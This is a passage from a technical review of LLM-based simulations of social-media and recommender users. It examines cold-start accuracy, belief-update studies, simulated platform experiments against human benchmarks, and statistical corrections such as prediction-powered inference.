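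The teams improved performance by 21.9% in the development phase and by 9.1% in the final. The development gain is less impressive than it looks because LLM agents had produced all the "correct" ratings and reviews in that phase, so a team could improve by getting better at imitating other simulated reviewers. The organizers used simulated data to test agents on new users and to stop teams from tuning their agents to public data. Real reviews made up 60% of the test in the final, but only the best 20 teams entered it. Their agents had less room left to improve, so the smaller gain does not prove that real people were harder to imitate.

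The top three agents all retrieved information about the user and the item, planned a review and then wrote it, using a different prompt template for each platform. One, ASC, also corrected the LLM's rating using the average and variance of the ratings by that user and for that item. This is close to the shrinkage formula, with an item average added. Another split reviews into aspects such as service and product quality. The third left the rating to the LLM, so an agent could do well without a statistical correction. Yan and colleagues do not report how much each component contributed, or how a formula with no LLM would have scored in this track. That comparison would be easy to make, and without it nobody can tell how much the LLM's predictions reflected about the reviewers beyond their averages.

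### What the 0.97 correlation measures

Yan and colleagues conclude that their simulated reviews are a reliable substitute for real ones. They scored each submitted agent on both kinds of data. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.97 across 179 agents in the user-modelling track and 0.92 across 196 agents in the recommendation track.

These are correlations between the scores of competing agents, not between simulated and real reviewers. Suppose three agents have errors of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 stars on real users, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 stars on simulated ones. The correlation is perfect, although the simulated users are far more predictable than the real ones. The simulated users could also give higher ratings than real users, or all behave alike, without changing the order of the agents. A high correlation is even more likely when the agents vary widely in quality, because an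 agent that fails to return a valid rating will do badly on any data.

Ranking agents correctly is useful to someone running a competition, but it does not justify using the simulated reviewers to forecast how real people will rate a new product. That would require directly comparing the simulated reviewers' ratings with those of real people.

Yan and colleagues also found that two samples of real data ranked agents less consistently than one might expect, with correlations of 0.73 in the user-modelling track and 0.58 in the recommendation track. A mixture of real and simulated data predicted scores on the second real sample slightly better in user modelling (0.75) and clearly better in recommendation (0.76). They take this as a reason to include simulated data. It may be a good reason, but it is weak evidence that the simulated users are realistic, because a less noisy test can predict agents'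 scores better whether or not its users resemble real people. Adding some simulated data to the training of three conventional recommenders also improved them. This is slightly more direct evidence of realism, since the simulated choices must have contained some usable information about taste.

### New reviewers on Amazon, Goodreads and Yelp

An overlapping team, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), then tested cold start separately in *AgentRecBench*. They gave agents 20 items, one of which the user had actually chosen, and had them rank the items by how well they suited the user. The score is the average of three percentages: how often the real choice came first, in the top three and in the top five. Random ranking would score $(5+15+25)/3 = 15$.

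The table shows scores with the model Qwen 72B. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary tasks and the second for users with few recorded interactions.

| Agent | Amazon | Goodreads | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LLM agent | 39.0 → 16.6 | 15.7 → 16.0 | 3.7 → 2.0 |
| The same with a memory | 37.3 → 16.3 | 17.3 → 18.3 | 5.3 → 3.3 |
| Baseline666 (first in the Challenge) | 69.0 → 48.7 | 45.0 → 36.7 | 7.0 → 1.3 |
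| RecHackers (second) | 54.0 → 44.7 | 45.3 → 38.3 | 7.7 → 1.0 |
| DummyAgent (third) | 44.0 → 44.7 | 46.0 → 39.3 | 5.3 → 1.7 |
| Agent4Rec | 23.3 → 25.7 | 9.3 → 40.7 | 5.7 → 2.3 |

On Amazon, the plain agent lost almost all of its advantage over random ranking when the user was new. Adding a memory didn't help, presumably because there was little to remember. Baseline666 kept about 60% of its advantage. Like the other two prize-winners, it gives the model carefully chosen details about each item, such as its description, average rating and number of reviews, which are available even when the user is new. All three may succeed partly by picking what most people would pick. That would be a better-informed version of the global mean. A platform could find it useful, but it would not make simulated newcomers differ from one another as real ones do.

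The amount of history doesn't easily explain some results. Agent4Rec scored four times higher for new Goodreads users than for ordinary ones, and DummyAgent did equally well for both on Amazon. The tests of new and ordinary users used different cases, and the new users' choices may have been easier to pick out in some of them.

The Yelp scores are little help in judging the effect of cold start, because every agent did worse than random ranking even for ordinary users. Yelp users are predictable to some extent, since matrix factorization, an older method that learns from many users' ratings at once, scored 42 and 66 on Yelp in a separate test of changing interests, while the LLM agents scored between 0 and 11. The agents may have ranked popular businesses too high when the real choice was an obscure one, or the program may have had trouble with Yelp's data, so the simulator needs debugging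 before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about Yelp users.

### People whose opinion nobody has recorded

A cold start can also occur when a simulator has no record of what a person thinks about the topic. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested this with 391 people in the UK. Each participant rated a statement about universal basic income from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three Reddit comments about it, and rated it again. They did the same for penalty shootouts in football and for weight-loss drugs. Six LLMs then simulated each participant individually. The prompt contained the person's demographics, a short personality test, their familiarity with the topic, their starting stance and the comments they had read.

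| Model | Average difference (human minus model) | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Pohl and colleagues detected that answers after reading were too high or too low on average for only one of the six models, Llama. This is a limited success for the other five, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. GPT-5 Mini, for example, had the smallest average difference but the second-largest errors. The spread of answers also differed significantly from people's for all six models, mostly because they gave too many neutral answers and too few strong ones. Much of the accuracy presumably came from including people's starting stances in the prompt, since people often kept them. The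 main results do not include the obvious baseline of predicting that nobody changes their mind.

When the researchers removed the starting stance and had the models infer it from the rest of the profile, all six inferred stances that were again too moderate. After the models updated these inferred stances, the final answers were significantly biased for every model, including the five that had shown no detectable bias before. In tests on three of the models, leaving out the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference as long as the real starting stance stayed in.

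The simulated participants also changed their answers more often than real people did, and in smaller steps. Real people often kept their original answer, but when they changed it, they sometimes moved a long way. The models' rankings of how convincing a person would find the three comments had almost no correlation with that person's own rankings (between −0.04 and 0.02). Each model tended to rank the same comments highest whichever person it was simulating, while real people disagreed with one another. A campaign that tested messages on simulated participants like these would probably find a clear winner that real people would not agree on.

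This is a serious problem for the simulated debates about gun control and similar subjects, which run for many rounds. Each round starts from the stances that the previous round produced, so even a simulation that begins with real opinions soon depends on simulated ones. Pohl and colleagues call this simulation drift. They did not measure it over several rounds, but their results with invented stances make it plausible. Many simulations begin with random opinions, so they have this problem from the start.

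*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result for starting opinions. In the study, 12 open models simulated 341 people who judged statements about immigration or oil and fuel, saw other participants' answers, and could then revise their own. Given each person's demographics and personality, the best model's starting answers had a correlation of 0.31 with the person's. Most of the non-reasoning models chose the middle of the scale most often, but all the reasoning models chose the lowest rating most often. Spreading out a model's answers to correct a bias towards neutral ones therefore won't work for every model.

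When revising their answers, 11 of the 12 models followed other people's answers more closely than human participants did. The models did better at choosing whom to follow. The people they picked had an average opinion close to that of the people the participant had picked, partly because both chose from the same few people. Compared with participants, though, the models picked people whose opinions were further from their own starting opinions.

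### Asking a few questions

The belief studies suggest an easy remedy in asking users about their views. One question about the subject improved the simulations more than a whole demographic and personality profile did. But this works only for subjects that researchers can name in advance, and a social feed may cover hundreds.

Interviews cover more topics, and Park and colleagues' two-hour interviews made simulated survey answers clearly more accurate. But the interviews did not improve predictions in the economic games. This is consistent with *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), which concludes that interviews reveal people's traits but not the rules they use to make decisions.

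Choosing questions well can reduce the number a new user has to answer. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) first learn from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. For a new person, their program picks the question whose answer should be most informative, updates its estimates of all the other preferences, and picks the next. It matched 80.8% of people's preferences, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning, and needed 2.5 to 15 times fewer interactions. The preferences concerned how an AI assistant should answer, such as whether to include worked examples. Political opinions or tastes in videos may be less closely correlated, so the gain may be smaller for simulated social-media users.

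### Borrowing from similar users

A platform can also fill gaps in a user's record with data from similar users, without asking anybody. In *Persona-DB*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to predict whether Twitter users would respond positively, negatively or neutrally to a news headline, and how strongly. Their program has the model extract opinions from a user's posts and infer broader values from them. It then finds other users with similar values and draws a quarter of the entries in the prompt from those users' records. The table shows results for the 100 users with the shortest histories, about 14 interactions each.

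| Information in the prompt | Right sentiment | Correlation of intensity |
|---|---|---|
| The user's full history | 68.0% | 0.42 |
| A summary of the history | 69.9% | 0.45 |
| History with inferred opinions and values | 73.8% | 0.53 |
| The same, with entries from similar users | 77.7% | 0.57 |

Most of the improvement came from processing the user's own posts, and borrowing added about four points of accuracy. The percentages are consistent with a test of 103 responses. If so, borrowing led to only four more correct predictions, too few to rule out chance. With the full history in the prompt, the model predicted these users more accurately than it did the whole test set, where its accuracy was 59.6%, perhaps because their responses were less varied.

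The follow network also provides information about quiet users, since people who rarely post still choose whom to follow. SocialSense, an earlier system by Sun and colleagues, connects each user to the accounts they follow, the news they have responded to and the values that an LLM infers from their profile and posts. A neural network then passes information along these connections. For users with fewer than 50 past posts, SocialSense predicted the sentiment of responses with 71% accuracy, compared with 61% for the best of three other trained models. For users who appeared only in the test data, it reached 63%, against 56%.

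Sun and colleagues call these users "lurkers", but their limit of fifty posts is generous for that term, and everyone in both tests had responded to at least one headline. People who never respond leave no replies to compare with predictions, so a platform would have to check its simulations of them against what they view or skip. A platform that hasn't been built yet has no follow network and no similar members whose data it could use. Its designers can still question people who might join, or use data from an existing platform's users if they are willing to assume that people will behave the same way on the new one.

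## Testing changes to a platform on simulated users

A platform can test a new feed on simulated users instead of real ones by running two copies of a simulated population, changing the feed in one and comparing the outcomes. Only the difference between the copies matters, and a simulator can get that right even if its users post too much or write too politely. It can also get the difference wrong without anyone noticing, because most proposed changes haven't been tested in an experiment on real people.

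### Six changes to a small network

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested six platform changes on a simulated network of 500 agents. They took the personas from a survey of US voters and had a language model expand each into a biography. At each of 10,000 steps, the program picks an agent at random and shows it ten posts, five from accounts it follows and five popular ones from accounts it doesn't. The agent, run by GPT-4o-mini, reposts something or writes a post about one of ten news headlines, and it can also follow other users. The follower network grows out of these choices.

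Even without any changes, the network had three problems that researchers often see in real platforms. The first is that agents mostly followed their own party. Larooij and Törnberg measure this with an index,

$$\frac{E-I}{E+I}$$

where $E$ is the number of follower links between political groups and $I$ the number within them. The average was −0.84, so about 92% of links stayed within a group. Attention was also very unequal, with the top tenth of users holding 75% to 80% of all followers. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same number and 1 if one user has them all, was 0.83. Finally, more partisan users had slightly more followers, but this pattern is faint. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in follower numbers.

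The table shows what each change did, averaged over five runs.

| Change | Most followers of any user | Most reposts of any post | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 243 | – |
| Strangers' posts in order of time | 56 | 57 | Much less inequality, but more influence for partisan users |
| Less weight for popular posts | 132 | 121 | Less inequality |
| More posts from the other party | 188 | 181 | Little |
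| More posts that score high for empathy and reasoning | 168 | 180 | More links between parties, less advantage for partisan users, slightly more inequality |
| Hidden repost and follower counts | 190 | 169 | Little, though agents followed and reposted more |
| Hidden biographies | 192 | 200 | Little |

The chronological feed lowered the Gini coefficient for followers to 0.51. Under the original feed, popular posts got extra views, which brought them more reposts and then more views. The chronological feed broke this loop. The language model probably had little to do with the result, because even agents that reposted at random would spread their attention more evenly if popular posts lost their extra views.

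Favouring empathetic posts moved the index from −0.84 to −0.74, so about 13% of links crossed party lines instead of 8%. But one of the five unmodified runs also scored −0.74, so part of the improvement may be due to chance.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie in the basic design of social media, since they appeared "in the absence of recommendation algorithms". That description doesn't fit their standard feed, because popularity determined half of what each agent saw. The chronological version is a better test of the claim, and its results are mixed. Partisan clustering persisted, as they argue, but much of the inequality disappeared when the popularity ranking was removed.

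The clustering may come partly from the model. Shirani and Bayati cite a 2024 paper by Chang and colleagues whose title reports that LLMs "overestimate political homophily", the tendency to connect with people of the same politics. Hiding biographies made little difference here, presumably because the posts revealed users' politics.

This simulation also could not show users losing interest. In the standard version, agents reposted in 52.5% of steps and wrote a post in 47.4%, so an agent almost always did something when the program picked it. Larooij and Törnberg note that chronological feeds often reduce engagement on real platforms. A platform would care about that drop more than about almost anything else in the table.

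They are fairly modest about what the study can show without human data. They built a minimal model to look for mechanisms, did not try to match any particular platform, and call the findings a starting point for further research. They did not measure whether users would like the changed platforms. However, they treat the measured effects as upper bounds on what a real platform could achieve, because they applied each change in an extreme form. That holds only if agents respond to the changes at least as strongly as people do. If follower counts influence GPT-4o-mini less than they influence people, hiding the counts could have a larger effect on a real platform than it did in the simulation.

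The evidence that the network is realistic also has a weakness that the same two researchers criticized in their review of 35 simulations. The network reproduces well-known patterns, but the model may have learned these from research about them. The researchers repeated the unmodified simulation with two other models and got similar patterns, but they report results for the six changes only with GPT-4o-mini.

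Liu, Le and colleagues used MOSAIC, their 2025 simulator, to compare fact-checking strategies for moderation by how far misinformation spread among agents. Li and colleagues cite MOSAIC as evidence that LLMs prefer accurate information whatever persona they have. This preference makes the moderation tests hard to interpret, because a fact-check changes less when agents already doubt false posts and looks too effective when they trust every correction.

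### Promoting news on a simulated X

Li and colleagues' study is one of the few that compare a simulated change with the same kind of change in a human experiment. They used agents in the OASIS simulator to test their ways of promoting verified news.

Each agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and had a name, username, age, gender and level of education. At each of 20 steps it received 40 real tweets and could like, comment, repost or follow. It remembered the last five steps. Unlike the agents in Amsterdam, these could not write posts for one another, and every feed came from a fixed pool of 467,312 tweets. The study is therefore closer to thousands of people reading alone than to a social network.

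The program assigned each agent to one of five groups:

- **Control:** an unmodified feed, with about one news post in every two feeds.
- **Two news posts:** two posts from 35 reliable news outlets replace two random posts.
- **Four news posts:** the same with four.
- **Top of the feed:** two added news posts move to the first and third positions.
- **Celebrity:** two added news posts appear under the name of a celebrity such as Taylor Swift or LeBron James, with a verified label.

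| Group | Actions on news per step | News as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Four news posts | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Celebrity | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Top of the feed | 1.618 | 40.8% |

Moving news to the top had by far the largest effect, over four times that of adding four posts at random positions. The groups ranked in the same order for agents of different ages, genders and levels of education.

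The size of this effect probably reflects how a language model processes text. In the control group, agents acted on 85% of ordinary posts in the first position but only 0.7% of those in the eleventh or lower. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll through it. The model receives all 40 posts as one long text, and models tend to make less use of some parts of long texts. Li and colleagues therefore warn against taking the size of the effect literally. They suggest separating a post's rank in the feed from its place in the prompt to show how much of the effect comes from the prompt.

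The celebrity result has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues told agents in the instructions that they "may see posts from famous celebrities marked with (Verified)", which draws attention to the feature being tested. The effect appeared mainly in reposts and follows. Li and colleagues know of no comparable human study.

Before the analysis, the researchers dropped 1,165 of the 15,000 agents because these never acted. If the groups began at equal size, the control group lost about 18% of its agents and the other groups lost 4% to 6%. Experimenters usually avoid excluding people for what they do after a treatment starts, because the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. Here the exclusions probably made the effects on the number of actions look slightly smaller, since the excluded control agents had taken no actions on news. The exclusions also removed the only agents that behaved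 like people who read without reacting. The remaining agents acted at almost 99% of steps.

### The YouTube benchmark

*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) is the human benchmark. The researchers recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users to install a browser extension for four weeks. For one group, in the second and third weeks, the extension played news videos in a hidden tab every ten minutes, so that YouTube's recommender would treat the user as someone who liked news. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news. The final analysis covers 1,188 people.

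Misleading the recommender led these users to see and watch more news, which rose from 7.9% to 16.4% of their recommendations and from 4.5% to 18.7% of the videos they watched. They watched 1.01 more news videos per active day than the control group, and some of the increase lasted into the fourth week. The banner had no detectable effect on how much news people watched.

Li and colleagues compare this experiment with their two groups that had extra news at random positions. All the effects point the same way. To compare sizes, they divide the increase in news as a share of what users watched or acted on by the increase in news as a share of what they saw:

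| | Increase in news seen (points) | Increase in news chosen (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on YouTube | 11.99 | 16.29 | 1.36 |
| Agents, two news posts | 4.93 | 6.55 | 1.33 |
| Agents, four news posts | 9.86 | 10.98 | 1.11 |

A user who picks posts at random would score 1.00, so the ratios are less impressive than they look. If news makes up ten more percentage points of the feed, it also makes up ten more points of a random user's choices. The agents with four news posts are closer to this random user than to the people on YouTube. The agents with two are much closer to the people, but only under the study's main statistical model. An alternative model in the appendix, which averages the share of news at each step, gives increases of 4.5 and 7.6 points, or ratios of about 0.9 and 0.8.

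The human ratio is also uncertain. Yu and colleagues report a gap of 8.73 points between the groups' recommendations. Li and colleagues recalculated it from the public data as 11.99 so that they could average exposure and viewing in the same way. Their reason is sensible, but with the original figure the human ratio would be 1.87, well above both simulated ratios. The two studies also differ in platform, duration and what counts as choosing news, and they share two authors.

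Agreement in direction was easy to achieve, because more news in a feed gives users more news to react to. Li and colleagues did not simulate the banner, which would have been a more demanding test. Real users ignored it, but a model trained to follow instructions may well do what a banner suggests. A simulator that correctly predicted no effect would have shown something that random choice could not.

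### A message to voters

Shirani and Bayati's election simulator has a much larger human benchmark. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) report an experiment on US Facebook users on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million people saw a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. Another 611,000 saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then checked public voting records for 6.3 million users.

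The message with friends raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, and the plain reminder did not change it. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant rise in voting, so the direction of the effect on real people is well established.

| | Facebook | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
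| Direct effect of the message with friends | 0.39 points | 3.9 points |
| Effect of the plain reminder | 0.00 points | 1.2 points |
| Votes gained through other people for each vote gained directly | 4.7 | 0.4 |

The simulation ranked the two messages correctly, but the direct effect was ten times as large as in the Facebook experiment. The 5.6-point total effect of the message with friends also includes its spread between agents. Shirani and Bayati give several reasons for the difference. Their agents saw the message repeatedly over the month before the election, whereas Facebook users saw it on one day. The agents also had no jobs, errands or other news to distract them. Experiments with other ways of contacting voters have raised turnout by 1 to 10 points, so a direct effect of 3.9 points is not unreasonable for a month-long campaign. But because the conditions were so different, the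 comparison with Facebook is weak evidence for or against the size of the simulated effect.

The program's method of measuring votes probably inflates the effect further. The message appears directly above a question about how likely the agent is to vote. On election day, the prompt repeats the agent's latest answer and asks whether it voted. This prompt largely guarantees that the effects on intentions and turnout will be similar, though Shirani and Bayati take the similarity as a sign that stated intentions are a good guide to voting.

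For people, saying they voted and actually voting are clearly different. On Facebook, adding friends' pictures to a reminder to vote raised clicks on "I Voted" by 2.08 percentage points but verified votes by only 0.39. A simulated vote is closer to the click, since it takes the agent no effort.

The error in how the effect spreads may matter more for planning a campaign. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 through other people. Nearly all of this spread ran through close friends, who made up 7% of friendships and probably also met in person. The simulation leaves out conversations away from the platform, so most of the simulated effect comes directly from the message. A campaign that relied on the simulation would spend too much on reaching individuals and too little on reaching groups of friends.

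### When errors cancel

Suppose that $Y_0$ is how much real users do something before a change and $Y_1$ how much they do it afterwards, and that the simulator is off by $b_0$ and $b_1$. The simulated effect is then

$$(Y_1+b_1)-(Y_0+b_0) = (Y_1-Y_0)+(b_1-b_0)$$

If the two errors are equal, the last term is zero and the simulated effect is exactly right, however wrong the levels are. Suppose real users react to 10% of posts under the old feed and 12% under the new one. A simulator whose users react to 30% and 32% shows roughly three times the real activity but gets the two-point increase right. Li and colleagues' study could therefore be useful in principle, even though its agents react to something at nearly every step.

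For a simulation to measure the effect of a change correctly, its error has to be constant on the scale the researcher uses, whether absolute or relative. If the real figure rises from 10% to 12%, a simulator that triples all activity would show a rise from 30% to 36%. The relative increase of 20% is correct, but the absolute increase is six percentage points instead of two. Researchers seldom know in advance which kind of error they have, so it makes sense to report both the absolute and the relative change.

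Errors do not cancel if they depend on the change being tested. Suppose a warning label reduces real sharing of a post from 10 users in 100 to 9. Without the label, 15 in 100 simulated users share the post. With it, only 6 do, because the model responds to the label as if it were an instruction. The errors are +5 and −3, so the simulation shows a drop of nine users per 100 instead of one. Banners, labels and get-out-the-vote messages can all produce this kind of error because they reach the agent as text in a prompt. Changes to feed position can too, if the model gives too little weight to the later parts of its input.

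Interaction can magnify even a constant error. Suppose that each repost leads on average to $R$ further reposts. If $R$ is below 1, one original repost produces a total of

$$1+R+R^2+\dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

reposts, counting itself. Suppose a new feed raises the real $R$ from 0.5 to 0.6. The total rises from 2 to 2.5. The simulated users repost a little too readily, so their $R$ is 0.2 too high both times and goes from 0.7 to 0.8. The simulator gets the effect on each user's behaviour exactly right, yet its total rises from 3.3 to 5. That is an increase of 1.7 reposts instead of 0.5, more than three times too large.

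Li and colleagues' agents cannot have this problem because they never affect one another. In Shirani and Bayati's simulator, by contrast, the effect of the message with friends on stated intentions grew from about 1.5 points in early rounds to about 4 by the end. The Amsterdam network ran for 10,000 steps, and each step changed what later agents saw. AgentSociety's test of account suspensions also depended on how messages passed between agents. Errors in such simulations can grow, or shrink if agents influence one another too little, so dividing the result by a standard factor cannot correct it.

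Searching for the best policy makes the simulator's errors a bigger problem. *PolicySim*, which simulates X and Weibo, automatically adjusts recommendations and users' visibility until the simulated users come closer to a goal, such as more contact between opposing views. If ten policies would have the same effect on people but the simulator errs differently about each, the search will choose the one whose error makes it look best. *PolicySim* fine-tunes its agents on platform data, which should reduce the errors, but a search will still favour policies that the remaining errors make look better.

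### Whether the method is ready

Researchers disagree about how much to trust simulated experiments. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. They accept that simulated people are too uniform, biased and sycophantic, that models can produce humanlike answers through processes unlike human ones, and that accuracy in one setting may not carry over to another. But they think these problems can be addressed, for example with richer prompts and fine-tuning on social-science data.

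*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* argues that better agents would not be enough to make simulations accurate, because what people do on a platform also depends heavily on who sees what, who acts when, and what each person knows at the start. Many simulators set these conditions in the prompt or by default. For instance, a researcher who tests a new moderation rule by describing it in every agent's prompt has assumed that every user has heard of it. On a real platform many would not have, so the simulated effect would be too large even if each agent reacted exactly as an informed person would. The paper therefore recommends that researchers write out these assumptions and record how they work. It argues that the assumptions exist anyway and are harder to check when hidden in a prompt, which is its answer to the objection that writing them out brings back the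 rigid rules LLM agents were supposed to replace.

Wu and colleagues argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that researchers should state which conclusions a simulation can and cannot support, and rely on it more for collective patterns than for individual trajectories.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Anthis and colleagues recommend only pilot and exploratory studies for now, and *AI Agents Alone* does not reject agents. But it attributes to Anthis and colleagues the view that sufficiently human-like agents would produce realistic collective behaviour on their own. That is a much stronger claim than that pilot studies are worthwhile, and evidence for one need not support the other.

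Researchers could test the stronger claim by simulating platform changes whose effects on real people they can measure. They would simulate each change four times, once for each combination of a weaker or better user model with a crude or detailed platform model. If the better user model reduced the error in the predicted effect even on the crude platform, the result would support the optimists. If the error stayed large until the researchers modelled exposure and timing properly, the critics would be right that agents alone are not enough.

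Researchers should make the predictions before the human results are available, as Li and colleagues also recommend. The changes tested should include some that have no effect, such as the YouTube banner, and some that backfire, as exposure to opposing views did for Republicans on Twitter. Otherwise a simulator can score well by predicting that everything works. The simulator should also have to beat a single prompt asking for the result and, for changes to the feed, a simulated user who chooses at random. *AI Agents Alone* adds a check that needs no human data, which is to reword the prompts, change the random seed and see whether the same policy still performs best.

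A simulator used for pilot studies can be less accurate, because it only needs to pick a promising change. With five candidates, a random pick would find the best one a fifth of the time. If the change the simulator ranked first turned out best in 20 of 40 human experiments, the simulator would be well worth using, even if it overestimated effects tenfold. If that happened in only 10, it could easily be luck, since random picks would average 8. Existing comparisons cover far fewer than 40 experiments. Together, the YouTube and Facebook experiments test two kinds of change, and the results of both were published before anyone ran the simulations.

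## Correcting simulated users with a small sample of real ones

Researchers can correct a simulation with data from even a few hundred real users. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposes studies that treat people as the gold standard and a language model's predictions as "potentially informative observations". The design builds on prediction-powered inference (PPI), a statistical method for combining a few real measurements with many machine predictions, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023. The corrected estimates are valid even if the simulator is poor, but in that case they are little better than estimates from the real users alone.

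### How the correction works

The researcher simulates a large population, and also simulates each person in a small sample of real users. The estimate is the average over the simulated population plus the average difference between the real users and their own simulations:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i - f(X_i)\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the size of the simulated population, $n$ the number of real users, $Y_i$ what real user $i$ did, and $f(X_i)$ what that user's simulation did. The first sum covers simulated users with no observed counterpart, and $\tilde X_j$ is the profile of simulated user $j$.

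Suppose 12% of the simulated population shares a post. Among 200 real users, 8% share it, while 11% of their simulations do. The simulator overestimates sharing by three percentage points for these 200 people, so the corrected estimate for the population is $12 + (8 - 11) = 9\%$.

The estimate is higher than the 8% observed because the simulations of these 200 people share the post slightly less often than the simulated population does (11% against 12%). This suggests that the sample happens to contain too few people who would share such a post, and the formula adjusts for that.

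The correction removes bias whatever its cause. If the simulator overestimates by $b$ on average, the first term is too high by $b$ and the second term averages $-b$, which cancels the error. Hullman and colleagues stress that this holds over many possible samples, and that any single sample can still give too high or too low an estimate.

The same method works for experiments. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) derives versions for randomized trials that correct each condition separately. In the earlier warning-label example, real users in both conditions would reveal the simulator's errors of +5 and −3. Removing those errors would recover the true effect, a drop of one user in 100 rather than the simulated drop of nine. Researchers would still have to show the label to real users, so the method can make a trial smaller but cannot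 replace it.

### What the correction assumes

The paired users must be a random sample of the population the researcher wants to describe, and the larger set of simulated profiles must come from the same population. Suppose the simulator overstates sharing by two points for the 20% of users who post daily and by six points for everyone else, or 5.2 points overall. A paired sample of only daily posters would remove just two of those points. This matters for social media because most of the available test data comes from heavy users. Researchers can reweight an unrepresentative sample if they know how it differs from the population. Hullman and colleagues also describe a method that remains valid if either the weights or the model of people's answers is correct.

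The model must not have learned from the paired users' answers, because its errors would then be smaller for them than for everyone else. The simulator must also use the same model and prompt for both groups.

The standard method also assumes that the users are independent. If 200 people can see each other's posts and many of them copy one early sharer, they provide less information than 200 people acting separately, and the usual margin of error will be too small.

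### How fidelity determines the gain

The formula above gives the simulator full weight. A later version, PPI++, multiplies every simulated answer by a weight $\lambda$, which the researcher estimates from the data. With an unlimited number of simulated users, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of real and simulated answers, and $\rho$ is the correlation between each person's real and simulated answers. The variance is smallest at $\lambda = \rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_f$, where it equals $\sigma_Y^2(1-\rho^2)/n$. An ordinary sample of $m$ people has a variance of $\sigma_Y^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives

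$$m = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

This is the effective sample size, the number of real people who would give an equally precise estimate without any simulation.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Gain | What 200 real users are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 202 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 220 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 267 |
| 0.7 | 96% | 392 |
| 0.9 | 426% | 1,053 |

In a mixed-subjects design, the only property of a simulator that matters is how well its predictions correlate with real users' behavior. A simulator that assigns likes and replies to users at random in the right proportions matches the population's overall rates, but its correlation is zero, so it adds nothing to the real sample. One that makes every user far too active can still add a lot if it correctly predicts which users are more active than others. Studies that compare simulated and human data only on averages therefore don't show how useful a simulator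 would be in such a design.

The weight given to the simulation also affects the estimate's precision. In the example, 16 of the 200 real users and 22 of their simulations shared the post. If ten users shared it both in reality and in simulation, the correlation is 0.49. The best weight is then 0.42, which gives an estimate of 8.4%, about as precise as one from 262 real users alone. With full weight, the estimate would be only about as precise as one from 165 real users, so adding the simulation would make it less precise than using the 200 real users alone.

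People's inconsistency also limits the gain. In *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), Jessica Hullman points out that human behaviour in fields like psychology is too noisy for any model to predict very well. When Park and colleagues' interviewees played economic games, for example, their choices correlated at only 0.44 with their own choices two weeks later. If each choice is a stable tendency plus random noise, even a perfect simulator could reach a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.44} \approx 0.66$, which would add 79% to the effective sample. The simulations with the most information reached 0.11, which would add about 1%.

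### Gains found in practice

The measured gains are small. According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. It took about 78 simulated decisions to replace one human decision. If the formula for an average also applies to this study, the correlation between simulated and human decisions was about 0.35, and even unlimited simulated decisions would have raised the effective sample size only to about 11,400.

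In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested the correction on three survey questions, about food intake, living standards and the US Supreme Court. They used 100 real answers per question and small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini. The table shows averages over the three questions.

| How the model simulated people | Error, uncorrected | Error, best weight | Change in effective sample, best weight | Change, full weight |
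|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on earlier answers to the same survey | 35% | 3% | under +2% | −37% |
| Fine-tuned on other survey data | 86% | 3% | under +2% | −43% |
| Prompted with demographics | 56% | 4% | +4% to +5% | −32% |
| Prompted with a persona based on past answers | 51% | 5% | +7% | −36% |

The correction removed most of the error in every case, but combining 100 people with a simulation never gave a more precise estimate than 114 people alone would have. The best result came from personas on the food question and again implies a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and real answers. Giving the simulations full weight made the estimates much less precise, as in the example of the shared post.

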